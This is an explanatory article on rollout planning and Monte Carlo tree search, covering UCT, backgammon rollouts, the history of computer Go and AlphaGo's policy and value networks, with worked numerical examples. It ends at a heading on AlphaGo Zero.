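# Planning by simulated rollouts: how search explains machine choices that look counterintuitive

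## Planning by imagined trajectories: the basic ideas

Planning by simulated rollouts is a way for a computer program to choose an action. The program needs a model, a simulator that computes what follows from an action in a given situation. Starting from the present situation, the program uses the model to simulate many possible futures, scores how each one ends, and takes the action whose futures ended best on average. Each simulated future is called a rollout, or also a playout in games.

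Game programs made the method well known. The most famous is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the professional Go player Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game of that match looked wrong to skilled players. Researchers have also used the method outside games, for example to plan a series of repairs. In every case the program chooses by comparing averages over simulated futures, so explaining a surprising choice has to start with how the program forms those averages.

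### States, policies and values in a small game

In a simple game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The state is everything that matters for what can happen next, here the number of counters left and whose turn it is. An action is a legal move, here removing one or two counters. The model computes the next state by subtracting the counters removed and changing whose turn it is. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) describes games using the same parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a function that maps a state and an action to the next state, and a reward for each player when the game ends.

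A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A simple policy for the counter game is to toss a coin to choose between the legal moves. Once both players have a policy, every state has a value, which is the expected outcome from that state. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the value is the probability of winning. Suppose both players toss coins. A player who faces one counter must take it and wins, so the value is 1. A player who faces two counters wins only by taking both, which happens half the time, so the value is 1/2. Working backwards gives 1/4 for three counters and 5/8 for four.

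The minimax value is the outcome if both sides play perfectly. With four counters, a perfect player takes one. The opponent then faces three and has to leave one or two, which the first player clears. So for the player to move, four counters have a minimax value of 1 and three counters have a value of 0. When both players tossed coins, three counters had a value of 1/4, because the opponent sometimes missed the winning move. Both figures are correct, because a value depends on how the players play from that state on. A value computed for weak players can differ a great deal from the value under perfect play.

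In complex games, nobody can compute the minimax value of most positions, so programs have to work with estimates. Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout*, recall Claude Shannon's 1950 observation that a complete search of chess could in principle settle whether the starting position is a win, a loss or a draw, but would take so long that the answer will probably never be known.

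### Planning at the moment of choice

A program can do its computing in advance by training on many games and storing the result as a policy, often in a neural network. During a game, it plays the move the policy ranks highest. This is fast, much like a trained reflex, but the same policy has to handle every position that could arise.

The alternative is to wait until a position is on the board and then compute for that position alone. This takes time at each move. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that rollouts need a simulator that can start from any state the planner specifies, whereas several standard learning methods need only the trajectories they experience.

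Wu (2026), in *Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?*, argues that learning and planning share one mechanism, which is to sample trajectories and average their outcomes. A learner spreads this work over much of the state space, while a planner concentrates it on the states that matter for the current decision. A program can do both. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, trains a policy in advance and then improves on it again during play. *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) explains that it does so because the trained policy is still approximate.

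### Go, chess and the Elo rating

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and they capture a group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Players describe a stone's position by counting lines from the edge, so a stone on the third line is on the third one in.

Chess players start with sixteen pieces each on a board of 64 squares and win by checkmate, an attack on the king that the opponent cannot escape. Many games between strong players end in a draw. Players value a knight or bishop at about three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine. A sacrifice is a move that deliberately gives up material for another advantage.

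The usual measure of strength in both games is the Elo rating, a number that statisticians and federations compute from results. Only the gap between two ratings has a meaning. If one player stands d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A gap of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, a gap of 200 to 76%, and a gap of 400 to about 91%. Ratings are comparable only within the pool of players whose games produced them, so a program's rating from matches against other programs can't be compared with the ratings of human tournament players.

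### Averaging the rollouts

The simplest planner works as follows. For each legal action a in the present state s, the program takes that action in the model. A fixed policy then picks every later move, for both sides, until the game ends. The program records the outcome z and repeats the whole thing N times. Its estimate of the value of the action is the plain average,

Q(s, a) = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N) / N,

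and it plays the action with the highest average. The program does not have to keep the individual results. Wu gives the same average as a running correction, in which each new outcome moves the old estimate by 1/N of the difference between them, so that a count and an estimate for each action are enough.

Browne and colleagues call the method flat Monte Carlo when the program samples all actions evenly. They say it has reached world-champion level in bridge and Scrabble.

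In the counter game, with four counters and coin-tossing rollouts, the average for taking one counter settles at 3/4 and the average for taking two settles at 1/2. The planner therefore takes one, which is the best move. The 3/4 estimate is too low, since taking one wins by force and its true value is 1. But the planner's choice depends only on how the moves rank, so rollouts by a weak player can still yield a strong move when they rank the moves correctly.

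Random rollouts can also rank moves wrongly. Suppose a move allows ten replies, nine of which lose for the opponent and one of which wins immediately. Random rollouts score this move at 0.9, so it ranks above a sound move that scores 0.6, even though it loses to a competent opponent. Browne and colleagues note that such cases are easy to construct because flat Monte Carlo doesn't account for what the opponent is likely to do.

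Gundawar and colleagues found this problem in chess. For each legal move, their program uses one chess engine to predict the opponent's reply and a second to evaluate the resulting position. If the first engine predicts a bad reply, the position looks favourable and the program may choose a poor or even catastrophic move. In their experiments, the engine predicting replies had to be at least as strong as the real opponent. Even with very strong engines, the program made rare mistakes, which they attributed to using a single predicted reply instead of a full minimax search.

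### How many rollouts a decision takes

If neither the game nor the policy has any randomness in it, one rollout per action is the whole computation. Otherwise the average varies from one batch of rollouts to the next. For outcomes of 1 or 0 and a true win rate p, the typical size of that variation, the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

When p is near 0.5, the standard error is about 0.05 for 100 rollouts and 0.005 for 10,000, so making the estimate ten times more precise takes a hundred times as many rollouts.

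A planner compares moves, so the relevant error is the error in the estimated difference between their win rates. Suppose the true win rates of two moves are 0.52 and 0.50, and the program runs N rollouts for each. The standard error of the difference is √(0.52 × 0.48/N + 0.50 × 0.50/N), or about √(0.5/N). For the gap of 0.02 to equal two standard errors, N must be about 5,000, and the program then picks the better move about 98% of the time. With 500 rollouts per move, it picks the worse one about a quarter of the time. Halving the gap to 0.01 quadruples the number of rollouts needed to about 20,000 per move.

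The hard comparisons are also the ones where a mistake does the least harm. *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024), which deals with choosing a route through places of different worth on a limited budget, argues that as the gap between two competing actions grows, a wrong choice loses more but becomes less likely. Small losses still add up over a game. A player who gives away 0.02 at each of ten moves has turned an even position into a clearly worse one.

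### Why rollouts improve on the policy that plays them

The policy that plays the rollouts is called the base policy. In any state, its value is the average of the values of the actions it might take, weighted by how often it takes each one. The best of those actions is worth at least as much as the average. So if the rollout averages are exact, a player who uses them to pick the best action once, and then follows the base policy, expects to do at least as well as one who follows the base policy throughout.

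The same reasoning applies at every later turn until the game ends. A player who chooses by exact rollout values at every turn therefore does at least as well as the base policy from every state, and strictly better from some state unless the base policy was already the best possible. This result is known as policy improvement.

In the counter game, a coin-tosser with four counters beats another coin-tosser with probability 5/8. Choosing the first move by rollout values and tossing coins afterwards raises this to 3/4, and choosing every move by rollout values raises it to 1.

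*On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) stresses that rolling out a policy is guaranteed to improve on that policy, but not on any other. In a two-player game, the guarantee also assumes that the real opponent plays as the simulated one did. A rollout player that improves on its base policy against one opponent might do worse than the base policy against another.

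Sampling error weakens the guarantee further. *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008) makes the guarantee conditional on an adequate number of samples. *AlphaRank* (2024), a paper on finding the best of several alternatives by sampling them, says that a limited number of rollouts improves on the base policy only with some probability, which is higher when the base policy is good at finding the best alternative. A noisy planner can therefore do worse than its base policy. In the earlier example, if the base policy already plays the 0.52 move, a planner with 500 rollouts per move will switch to the 0.50 move about a quarter of the time, lowering its expected result to about 0.515.

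In theory, a program can repeat this step, using the improved player as the base policy for new rollouts. *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (2024), which uses rollouts to find the most probable sequence under a statistical model, states that enough repetitions lead to the best policy. In practice, every simulated move would then need thousands of rollouts of its own. The 2008 paper on rollout sampling concludes that a program has to store the improved policy in some compact form to keep improving it.

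### Backgammon in 1996

The theory does not give the size of the improvement, but evidence on this comes from an early experiment in backgammon, a race between two sets of 15 checkers in which dice determine the available moves. The word "rollout" comes from this game, where players judged a position by playing it out many times with new dice rolls. In *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy*, the text of a 1994 talk, Galperin (2025) described proving that the technique would improve on a learned evaluation as "formidable", although he had seen an improvement in every result.

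Tesauro and Galperin (2025) ran a fuller test two years later, in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, a 1996 paper that has since gone online. They had base players of very different strength each play rollouts for both sides. The weakest chose moves at random. Three were simple single-layer networks, at the level of a beginner or a modest club player. The strongest was TD-Gammon, Tesauro's neural network, which had learned backgammon by playing against itself.

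The rollouts took a lot of computation for the time. A typical position has about 20 legal moves, and the candidates often differ by only .01 points per game, where a win counts one, two or three points. Tesauro and Galperin expected to need 10,000 or more rollouts per candidate. The margins of error they report for whole games suggest a standard error of roughly .01 at that number, so a strict test of such small differences would need many more. They reduced the work by dropping candidates during the run if they had fallen clearly behind or were so close to the leader that the choice made no real difference. Choosing one move still took about a million decisions by the base player, which they spread over 16 to 32 processors of an IBM supercomputer.

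One test used full games against TD-Gammon playing without look-ahead. Without rollouts, the three simple networks lost 0.52, 0.65 and 0.32 points per game. With rollouts, the first two played about even with TD-Gammon (−0.01 and −0.02 points per game) and the third was slightly ahead (+0.04), with a standard error of about 0.02.

The second measure, which took less computation, was the average equity loss on about 800 test positions. Equity loss is the number of points a player gives up per move by not choosing the best one.

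| Base player | Length of rollouts | Loss without rollouts | Loss with rollouts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | To the end | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 times |
| Simple network 1 | To the end | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 times |
| Simple network 2 (network 1 with added noise) | To the end | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 times |
| Simple network 3 (extra inputs) | To the end | 0.0291 | 0.00749 | 3.9 times |
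| Small multi-layer network | 11 steps | 0.0152 | 0.00318 | 4.8 times |
| TD-Gammon | 7 steps | 0.0120 | 0.00181 | 6.6 times |

The gain surprised Tesauro and Galperin, who knew of no theoretical reason to expect so much. They also noticed that stronger base players tended to gain proportionally more. The last row calls for caution because rollouts by TD-Gammon supplied the correct answers for the test positions, so the network was partly graded against its own output, as the paper acknowledges. The full games don't have this problem, and for the simple networks the two measures agree.

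Rollouts cut random play's losses by more than half but still left it far behind every network in the table. A planner can greatly improve on a weak base policy, but how well it plays still depends on that policy.

### Rollouts that stop early

The last two rows of the table used truncated rollouts. The larger networks were at least a hundred times slower than the simple ones, too slow to play thousands of games to the end for each move. Tesauro and Galperin therefore stopped each rollout after a few steps and used the network's estimate of the position's value in place of the final result.

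Stopping rollouts early saves time in two ways. Each rollout has fewer steps, and the program needs fewer rollouts for the same precision because the scores vary less. They vary less because fewer dice rolls have intervened and because the network returns a graded estimate, whereas a finished game returns a whole number of points. Together, these savings made the method at least ten times faster. TD-Gammon took 65 seconds per move with thorough seven-step rollouts, and a faster version took 18 seconds with a loss of 0.00269. Tesauro and Galperin guessed that the best human players would have a loss between 0.005 and 0.006 on the same test, which would put both versions ahead of them, but the paper reports no match against people.

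Cutting rollouts short and scoring the final position with a network introduces a new kind of error. If the network overrates a certain type of position, every rollout that ends in such a position carries the same mistake, and averaging more rollouts does not remove it. Truncation also weakens the guarantee of improvement. *Reinforcement Learning for POMDP* (2020), a study of planning repairs when the planner cannot observe the full state, shows that the guarantee holds when the final estimate equals the true value of the base policy, and otherwise gives bounds on the error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* similarly notes that choosing by the value of an actual policy brings steady improvement, while looking one step ahead with an arbitrary estimate may not. *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* reports that a truncated rollout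 can even do worse than simple greedy choice, although the known examples are artificial and such failures seem to be rare in practice.

Both kinds of rollout scale well with depth. A search that examines every continuation multiplies its work at each step, so with 20 moves per turn, looking ten turns ahead means examining about ten trillion sequences. Running 10,000 rollouts of ten steps for each of the 20 moves takes two million simulated steps. Rollouts need less work because a fixed policy chooses all the later moves, but this is also the method's main weakness. As the number of rollouts grows, the averages converge to the value of each move under that policy, including its errors. If the policy never chooses a certain reply, running more rollouts will not correct the omission. Monte Carlo tree search addresses this by using the results of earlier simulations to choose better moves, for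 both sides, in later ones.

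## Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) records the average result of each simulated move and reply. When one reply works better for the opponent than the others, the search selects it more often in later simulations, and the averages move towards the value of the position under good play by both sides.

### The four phases

The program stores its record as a tree. The root node is the present position, and each branch is a move that leads to a node for the resulting position. Browne and colleagues list four items for each node: the position, the move that led to it, the visit count (the number of simulations through the node), and the sum of those simulations' outcomes. Dividing the sum by the visit count gives the node's average outcome. Many programs save memory by leaving out the position and recomputing it from the moves on the way down the tree.

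Each simulation has four phases. In the selection phase, the program starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing a move at each node by a rule based on earlier results, until it reaches a position with an untried move. In the expansion phase, it adds a node for one such move. Adding one node per simulation is usually enough. Winands reports in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that this saves memory and weakens play only slightly.

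The simulation phase is a rollout from the new node, with a fixed policy playing both sides as in flat Monte Carlo. In the backup phase, the program goes back up the path it took, adding one to each node's visit count and the outcome to its sum. A win for one player is a loss for the other, so the program keeps each node's sum from the viewpoint of the player who chose the move leading there. A simulation that we win adds 1 to the sums at nodes after our moves and 0 to the sums at nodes after the opponent's moves.

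Descriptions differ slightly in the names and order of the phases. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) calls them descent, roll-out, update and growth, with the new node added last.

The program repeats the four phases until its time runs out. Every result updates the tree immediately, so the program can stop after any simulation and still have a move to play. The tree grows unevenly because moves with good results receive more simulations. The program examines the consequences of those moves many turns deep, while it may look only a turn or two past a poor move. Gelly and colleagues point out that the tree still covers only a small part of the game. Outside the tree, the rollout policy makes the same mistakes as before.

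### The UCT formula

The selection rule has to avoid two errors. If the program always chose the move with the highest average so far, one unlucky loss could exclude a good move for the rest of the search. If it visited all moves equally often, it would waste most of its simulations on bad ones. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, and a gambler in front of a row of slot machines has the same difficulty, since every coin spent testing a poor machine could have gone into the best one.

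In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, took a known rule for bandit problems, UCB1, and applied it at every node of a search tree. They called the result UCT, for "UCB applied to trees". At each node, the program selects the child node with the highest score, where

score = average outcome + C × √( ln N(parent) / N(child) ).

The average outcome is the child's sum divided by its visit count, from the viewpoint of the player to move. N(child) is the number of visits to the child, and N(parent) is the number of visits to the node where the search is choosing a move. C is a constant set by the programmer. The second part of the score is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with few visits.

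Suppose C is 0.4 and the parent has had 100 visits. A child with 81 visits and an average of 0.60 gets a bonus of about 0.10 and scores 0.70. A child with only 4 visits and an average of 0.30 gets a bonus of 0.43 and scores 0.73, so the program visits it next even though its results have been much worse. That visit raises N(child) and shrinks the bonus. While the program visits other children, N(parent) rises and the bonus grows, but slowly, because the natural logarithm of N(parent) only doubles when N(parent) goes from 100 to 10,000. The program therefore never abandons a move, but it returns to a poor one less and less often. A child with no visits has an infinite bonus, so the program tries every move at a node once before it repeats any.

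The bonus comes from a statistical bound. If a slot machine has fixed odds and payoffs between 0 and 1, and C is √2, the probability that its true average exceeds its score after t plays across all machines is at most 1/t⁴, or one in 100 million after 100 plays. The score is thus a deliberately optimistic estimate, and the gambler plays the machine that could still plausibly be the best. Played this way, the expected loss from choosing the wrong machines grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays. For a large class of payoffs, no strategy can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

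The odds in a search tree change because the simulated players below a node change their choices as results come in. Kocsis and Szepesvári allowed for this by letting the constant vary. In practice, programmers set C by experiment. Winands gives 0.4 as an example and adds that C is often at or near zero once a program has other ways of finding promising moves. AlphaGo and AlphaZero use a related formula, PUCT, in which a neural network's prior adjusts the bonus.

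### A promising move with one refutation

The earlier example, in which flat averaging prefers a losing move (A) to a sound one (B), shows how the tree search works. We win after nine of the opponent's ten replies to A and lose after the tenth, the refutation. B wins 60% of the time, whatever the opponent replies.

Suppose that the first ten visits to A in the tree try each reply once. (If the program adds one node per simulation, the first visit to A only creates A's node, which shifts the figures below by one visit.) After ten visits, A has nine wins and an average of 0.9, as before. But it is the opponent's turn at this node, so the program ranks the replies by how well the opponent did. The refutation averages 1 and the other nine replies average 0. With C at 0.4, each reply has a bonus of 0.61, so the refutation scores 1.61 and the others score 0.61.

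The 11th visit therefore goes to the refutation, as do about the next 800, until the bonus of the other replies is large enough for the search to try one of them again. Each of these visits is a loss for us, so A's sum stays at nine wins while its visit count rises, and its average after n visits is 9/n. The average is exactly 0.6 at the 15th visit and falls to 0.56 at the 16th, which puts A behind B.

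The program uses the same formula at the root to divide its simulations between A and B. The table gives the result for C = 0.4, assuming that B's average stays at 0.6 and that the program tries the refutation after the other nine replies.

| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Average of A | Visits to B | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.64 | 6 | 0.60 |
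| 30 | 15 | 0.60 | 15 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 19 | 0.47 | 81 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 0.41 | 978 | 0.60 |

If the program stopped after 20 simulations, it would still play A. After 100, B is clearly ahead, and the program runs almost no further simulations of A.

A bystander sees only that the program declined a promising move. The program declined A because of a single reply, which never appears on the board since A wasn't played. The bystander may still be right to prefer A against weaker opponents. If the opponent replies at random, A wins 90% of the time and is the better move. Gelly and colleagues similarly observe about rollouts in general that positions with many ways to win have some practical value because real opponents are imperfect, but that the difference between an easy win and a hard one disappears against perfect play.

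The example also shows that the averages of rejected moves are rough estimates. A's minimax value is 0, but its average after 1,000 simulations is still 0.41, because the nine early wins remain in the sum and the program has stopped collecting new results for A. That average is far above A's real chance of winning against a good opponent. The error doesn't affect the choice of move, since A only has to rank below B.

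### Why the program plays the most visited move

When time runs out, the program has an average and a visit count for each move at the root. It usually plays the move with the most visits. This is a convention that the definition of UCT doesn't require, and Kocsis and Szepesvári's pseudocode instead returns the move with the highest average.

The argument for visit counts is that an average over a few simulations is unreliable. A move with three wins in four visits has an average of 0.75 and a standard error of about 0.22. A move with an average of 0.60 over 81 visits has a standard error of about 0.05. If a position has many moves with few visits each, some of them will have high averages by luck alone. The move with the best value is then likely to be just the luckiest one, as Coulom warned in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, the 2006 paper that first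 joined rollouts and a growing tree in this way. A high visit count is harder to get by luck, because the program has to keep preferring the move while each new visit gives its average another chance to fall.

Both rules usually pick the same move, since UCT keeps returning to the moves with high averages. They disagree mainly when the search ends soon after a move's average has changed. A rarely visited move may have the highest average because of a few recent wins, and then the visit count is the safer guide. But the visit count can also be out of date. Suppose the refutation of A lies so deep that the program finds it only after 1,000 visits, when A's average is 0.9. Even if every later visit is a loss, the average takes another 500 visits to fall to 0.6. By then A has 1,500 visits, and B may need hundreds more to catch up. A program that stops at that point and chooses by visits plays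 the refuted move.

When the two rules disagree, the program can search for longer. The Go program Erica kept searching until the most visited move also had the highest average. Browne and colleagues report that this raised its winning rate against the program GNU Go from 47% to 55%. Another option they list is to play the move with the highest lower confidence bound, which penalises moves with few visits.

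Coulom studied how a node in the tree should combine the results of its moves. The average is too low for the player to move, because it includes simulations of bad moves that the player would not actually choose. The maximum, which is the value of the best-looking move, is too high because a move can look best through lucky simulations. He measured both errors on 1,500 Go positions from games that his program had played against itself. For the true value, he used the program's own estimate after twice as many simulations. After 128 simulations, the average was about 3 points too low and the maximum was 37 points too high. The average remained slightly more accurate up to about 33,000 simulations, and the maximum was better from about 66,000. Coulom's program used a mixture of the two, which did better than either. UCT uses the average at every node, and this average approaches the best move's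 value as that move receives a growing share of the visits.

### What the convergence theorem promises

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved a theorem about UCT for decision problems that end after a fixed number of steps. As the number of simulations n grows, the error in the expected average at the root shrinks at least as fast as a constant multiple of ln n / n, and the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root falls to zero like some power of 1/n. Browne and colleagues state that in two-player games, the search therefore converges to the minimax values and picks the best move, given enough time and memory.

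The proof works upwards from the end of the game. At the lowest nodes the odds are fixed, so the bandit rule comes to favour the best move there. The results that reach the node above then become more stable, and the rule can find the best move at that node too. The same argument applies at each level up to the root. Kocsis and Szepesvári published only a sketch and left out most of the supporting proofs for lack of space. Later researchers have argued that the proof is incomplete because of how it treats the logarithmic bonus.

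Even if the theorem is right, it is little help in predicting what a program will do in a minute of search. The published bound falls as a power of 1/n. The exponent is ρ/2 × (gap/36)², where the gap is between the best move and the next best, and ρ is a positive constant of unstated size. For a gap of 0.1, the exponent is about four millionths of ρ. Unless ρ is enormous, the bound hardly falls for any number of simulations a computer could run. Real searches usually do much better than the bound, but the theorem does not show when they will.

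A small example shows how long the wait can be. Suppose the program has to choose between B and a third move, X. After X the opponent has only one legal reply, and the program then has ten continuations. Nine lose and one wins by force, so X is the best move, with a minimax value of 1. If the program tries the winning continuation last, X's first nine visits are all losses, and only the exploration bonus can make the program visit X a tenth time. With C at √2, the tenth visit comes after about 70 simulations. With C at 0.4, the value that worked so quickly for move A, it comes after about 600 million. The theorem guarantees that both searches eventually find the winning move, but with C at 0.4 the search takes too long for the program to play it.

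A large C does not solve the problem in every position. In the A and B example with C at √2, the search returns to one of the opponent's losing replies as early as the 14th visit to A, so A's average falls more slowly. No single value of C is best for both positions, and the program cannot determine beforehand which kind it is searching.

*Blazing the trails before beating the path* (Grill, Valko and Munos, 2016) describes the general form of this problem. UCT can search the branches that look best very deeply and explore the others too little, especially when a narrow path to the best result lies inside a branch that looks poor. In such cases, the number of simulations UCT needs for a given accuracy can grow faster than a double exponential, and UCT can do much worse than a search that samples all actions evenly.

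Kocsis and Szepesvári's own experiments were more favourable to UCT, though the problems were small. They built random game trees by giving each move a hidden number and deciding the winner by the sum of the numbers along the path. They compared UCT with flat Monte Carlo and with alpha-beta search, the classical method in chess, which computes minimax values and skips branches that cannot affect the result. Flat Monte Carlo kept choosing wrong moves at a substantial rate, even with more simulations. UCT converged to the correct move after a number of simulations roughly equal to the square root of the number of possible games, much like alpha-beta. For trees with eight moves per turn and eight turns, this is about 4,000 simulations for some 17 million possible games.

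The same rule doesn't help in Go. Gelly and colleagues put the number of legal move sequences at about 10³⁶⁰, and the square root of that is 10¹⁸⁰. No program can come near full convergence from an early position, so the strength of a Go program depends on how good its choices are long before it converges.

Winands notes that basic MCTS approaches the true value of a position but cannot prove that it has reached it. The MCTS-Solver extension addresses this for positions near the end of the game by marking finished games in the tree as definite wins or losses and passing these marks upwards. A forced loss then counts as certain instead of being averaged with other results.

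### Newer accounts of the algorithm

Wu argues that MCTS follows a single policy both inside the tree and in the rollout beyond it, though descriptions usually treat the two as separate parts. The policy uses stored results in positions the program has visited and is still the initial policy everywhere else. On this view, selection, expansion and rollout together sample one trajectory, and backup updates an ordinary running average. Wu's paper is a teaching note with no new algorithm, but it clarifies how MCTS differs from flat Monte Carlo. Both average the outcomes of simulated games, but MCTS also uses those averages to choose moves in the next game.

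On this view UCT is only one possible selection rule. Wu mentions two simpler ones: playing the best-looking move most of the time and a random one otherwise, or choosing moves with probabilities that rise with their averages. A bandit rule may also be the wrong kind for planning. Coulom observed in 2006 that a gambler pays for every play of a poor machine, whereas a planner loses nothing by simulating a bad move, provided it plays a good one in the end. Domshlak and Feldman go further in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* and argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for a program that has to decide one move at a time.

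To reduce the number of simulations needed, Grill and colleagues propose an algorithm called TrailBlazer. It discards an action once it is very likely worse than another, and it estimates each point in the tree only as precisely as the decision above it requires. If the best action is clearly better than the others everywhere along the good paths, the number of samples grows only with the inverse square of the permitted error, the same rate as plain averaging with no choices to make. The guarantee covers a single decision-maker facing chance events but not games against an opponent, although Grill and colleagues think their proof might extend to them.

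Recent work also tries to run more simulations at the same time, which is difficult because each selection depends on the results of earlier simulations. If a program starts several simulations from the same statistics, UCT sends all of them down the same path. In programs that replace the rollout with a neural network's evaluation, they also return the same value, so the extra work is wasted. In *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026), the program selects moves at random, with higher probabilities for moves with better values, so that parallel simulations spread over different paths. It merges any duplicates, gives a batch with many duplicates less weight in the averages, and reduces the influence of very bad results from moves it has only just tried.

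The method performed about as well as, or better than, the usual ways of running MCTS in parallel on several tasks, including chess and full-size Go. A program with parallel hardware can therefore make better use of a fixed amount of time, but this does not mean that a decision needs fewer simulations in total.

### From random games to strong amateur Go

The idea of playing Go by random simulation predates Monte Carlo tree search. In *Monte Carlo Go* (1993), the physicist Brügmann borrowed it from methods for simulating cooling metals. His program, Gobble, played many random games to the end and chose the move with the best average result. It used no knowledge of Go beyond the rules, and it reached about 25 kyu on a small 9 by 9 board. This was a weak result, but a surprising one for random play. Amateur Go ranks run from 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan, and professionals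 have a separate dan scale.

Gobble kept one average for each move, regardless of when in the game the move occurred. Brügmann realised that some moves are good only as answers to particular other moves. He suggested storing separate averages for a move according to which earlier move it followed, then according to longer sequences of earlier moves, and noted that in the limit this becomes a complete tree search. He also recognised that more detailed records need more games to fill them.

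Coulom solved this in 2006 by keeping detailed records only near the root and letting them grow with the number of simulations. He also named the method. His program, Crazy Stone, chose moves roughly according to their probability of being better than the current best, rather than by UCT. It never permanently discarded a move, because one that looks bad in random games can improve greatly once the search finds the right follow-up. Crazy Stone won the 9 × 9 gold medal at the 11th Computer Olympiad. It still lost 100-game matches to GNU Go, a conventional program written around Go knowledge, winning 25% of games with four minutes of thinking time and 36% with sixteen. Coulom found that it lost mostly through deep tactical sequences that GNU Go found easily, and that its wins came from better assessment of the whole board.

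UCT appeared in the same year, and programmers quickly adopted it. *Modification of UCT with Patterns in Monte-Carlo Go* reports that MoGo was the first Go program to use it, and that MoGo played much better when its rollouts followed common stone patterns than when they were purely random. A weaker Go player can receive a handicap of extra stones, placed on the board before the game starts. According to *Monte Carlo Go*, a chapter in GNU Go's manual, MoGo was the first program to defeat a professional with a handicap of nine stones. In 2009 the program Fuego beat Zhou Junxun, a professional of the highest rank, 9 dan, on the small board without a handicap.

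Within about five years, Go programs had gone from weak kyu level to professional level on the small board and to strong amateur dan level on the full one. According to Winands, a professional could give a program a 20-stone handicap around 2004, but by 2014 an MCTS program could beat a 9-dan professional with a four-stone handicap.

Tree search alone did not achieve this on the full board. With around 200 legal moves in a typical position, a program that has to try every move at least once spends most of its simulations near the root. The strongest programs therefore also used rules and stone patterns to decide which moves to try first and how to play the rollouts. Programmers wrote much of this knowledge by hand, and Winands listed discovering it automatically as a task for future research.

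## How neural networks guide the search in AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search of earlier Go programs but took most of its Go knowledge from neural networks. A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to bring the network's outputs closer to the right answers on a large set of examples.

A policy network gives each move a prior, which is a probability assigned before any search, and the search concentrates on moves with high priors. A value network estimates the outcome of a position directly, so the search depends less on rollouts.

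### The four trained components of AlphaGo

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the components in the table below. The search uses all of them except the self-play policy network.

| Component | Training data | What it learned to do | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network | About 30 million positions from games by strong amateurs | Predict the human player's move | Supplies the priors |
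| Fast rollout policy | 8 million positions from human games on another server | Predict the human player's move, quickly | Plays the rollouts |
| Self-play policy network | About 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself | Win | Produces games for training the value network |
| Value network | 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game | Predict the winner | Evaluates positions in the search |

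DeepMind trained the policy network on positions from the amateur games, adjusting its weights to raise the probability of the move the human had played. On positions held back from training, its first choice matched the human move 57% of the time, while the best earlier result was 44%. One evaluation took 3 milliseconds, so a rollout of 200 moves would have taken more than half a second. The fast rollout policy needed only 2 microseconds per move because it relied mainly on small patterns of stones near the previous move and the candidate move. It matched the human move 24% of the time.

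The self-play policy network started as a copy of the policy network. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each game, training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. The trained network beat the original in more than 80% of games.

The value network was harder to train. DeepMind first used complete human games, labelling every position with the game's final result. Successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same label, so the network memorised the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million self-play games and took a single position from each, which brought the error to 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new data.

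The self-play policy network was a stronger player than the human-trained one, but AlphaGo performed better when its search used priors from the human-trained network. Silver and colleagues suggest that human players choose among a varied set of promising moves, whereas the self-play network concentrates on a single best move. The search needs several candidates to compare. The value network, however, gave better results when it was trained on games played by the stronger self-play network.

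### Mixing the estimate with a rollout

When a simulation reaches a leaf, the edge of the stored tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate v, and the fast rollout policy plays the game to the end with a result z. Both use a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The program combines them as

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z,

and AlphaGo used λ = 0.5, which gives the two equal weight.

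A single rollout carries little information, but AlphaGo adds a position to the tree only after more than 40 visits, so it usually plays many rollouts from the same leaf. Suppose the value network gives a leaf 0.10, and AlphaGo wins 26 of 40 rollouts from it. The rollouts average (26 − 14)/40 = 0.30, and averaging this with the network's 0.10 gives a combined value of 0.20.

DeepMind tested AlphaGo's mixture of value network and rollout evaluations against versions that used only one of the two, with five seconds per move. The mixed version had an Elo rating of 2,890, compared with 2,416 for rollouts alone and 2,177 for the value network alone, and it won at least 95% of its games against each. Silver and colleagues attribute this to the different ways the two evaluations are produced. The value network approximates the outcome of games between strong players that are too slow to use in rollouts,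 while a rollout reaches an actual final score but through weaker play.

### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero removed

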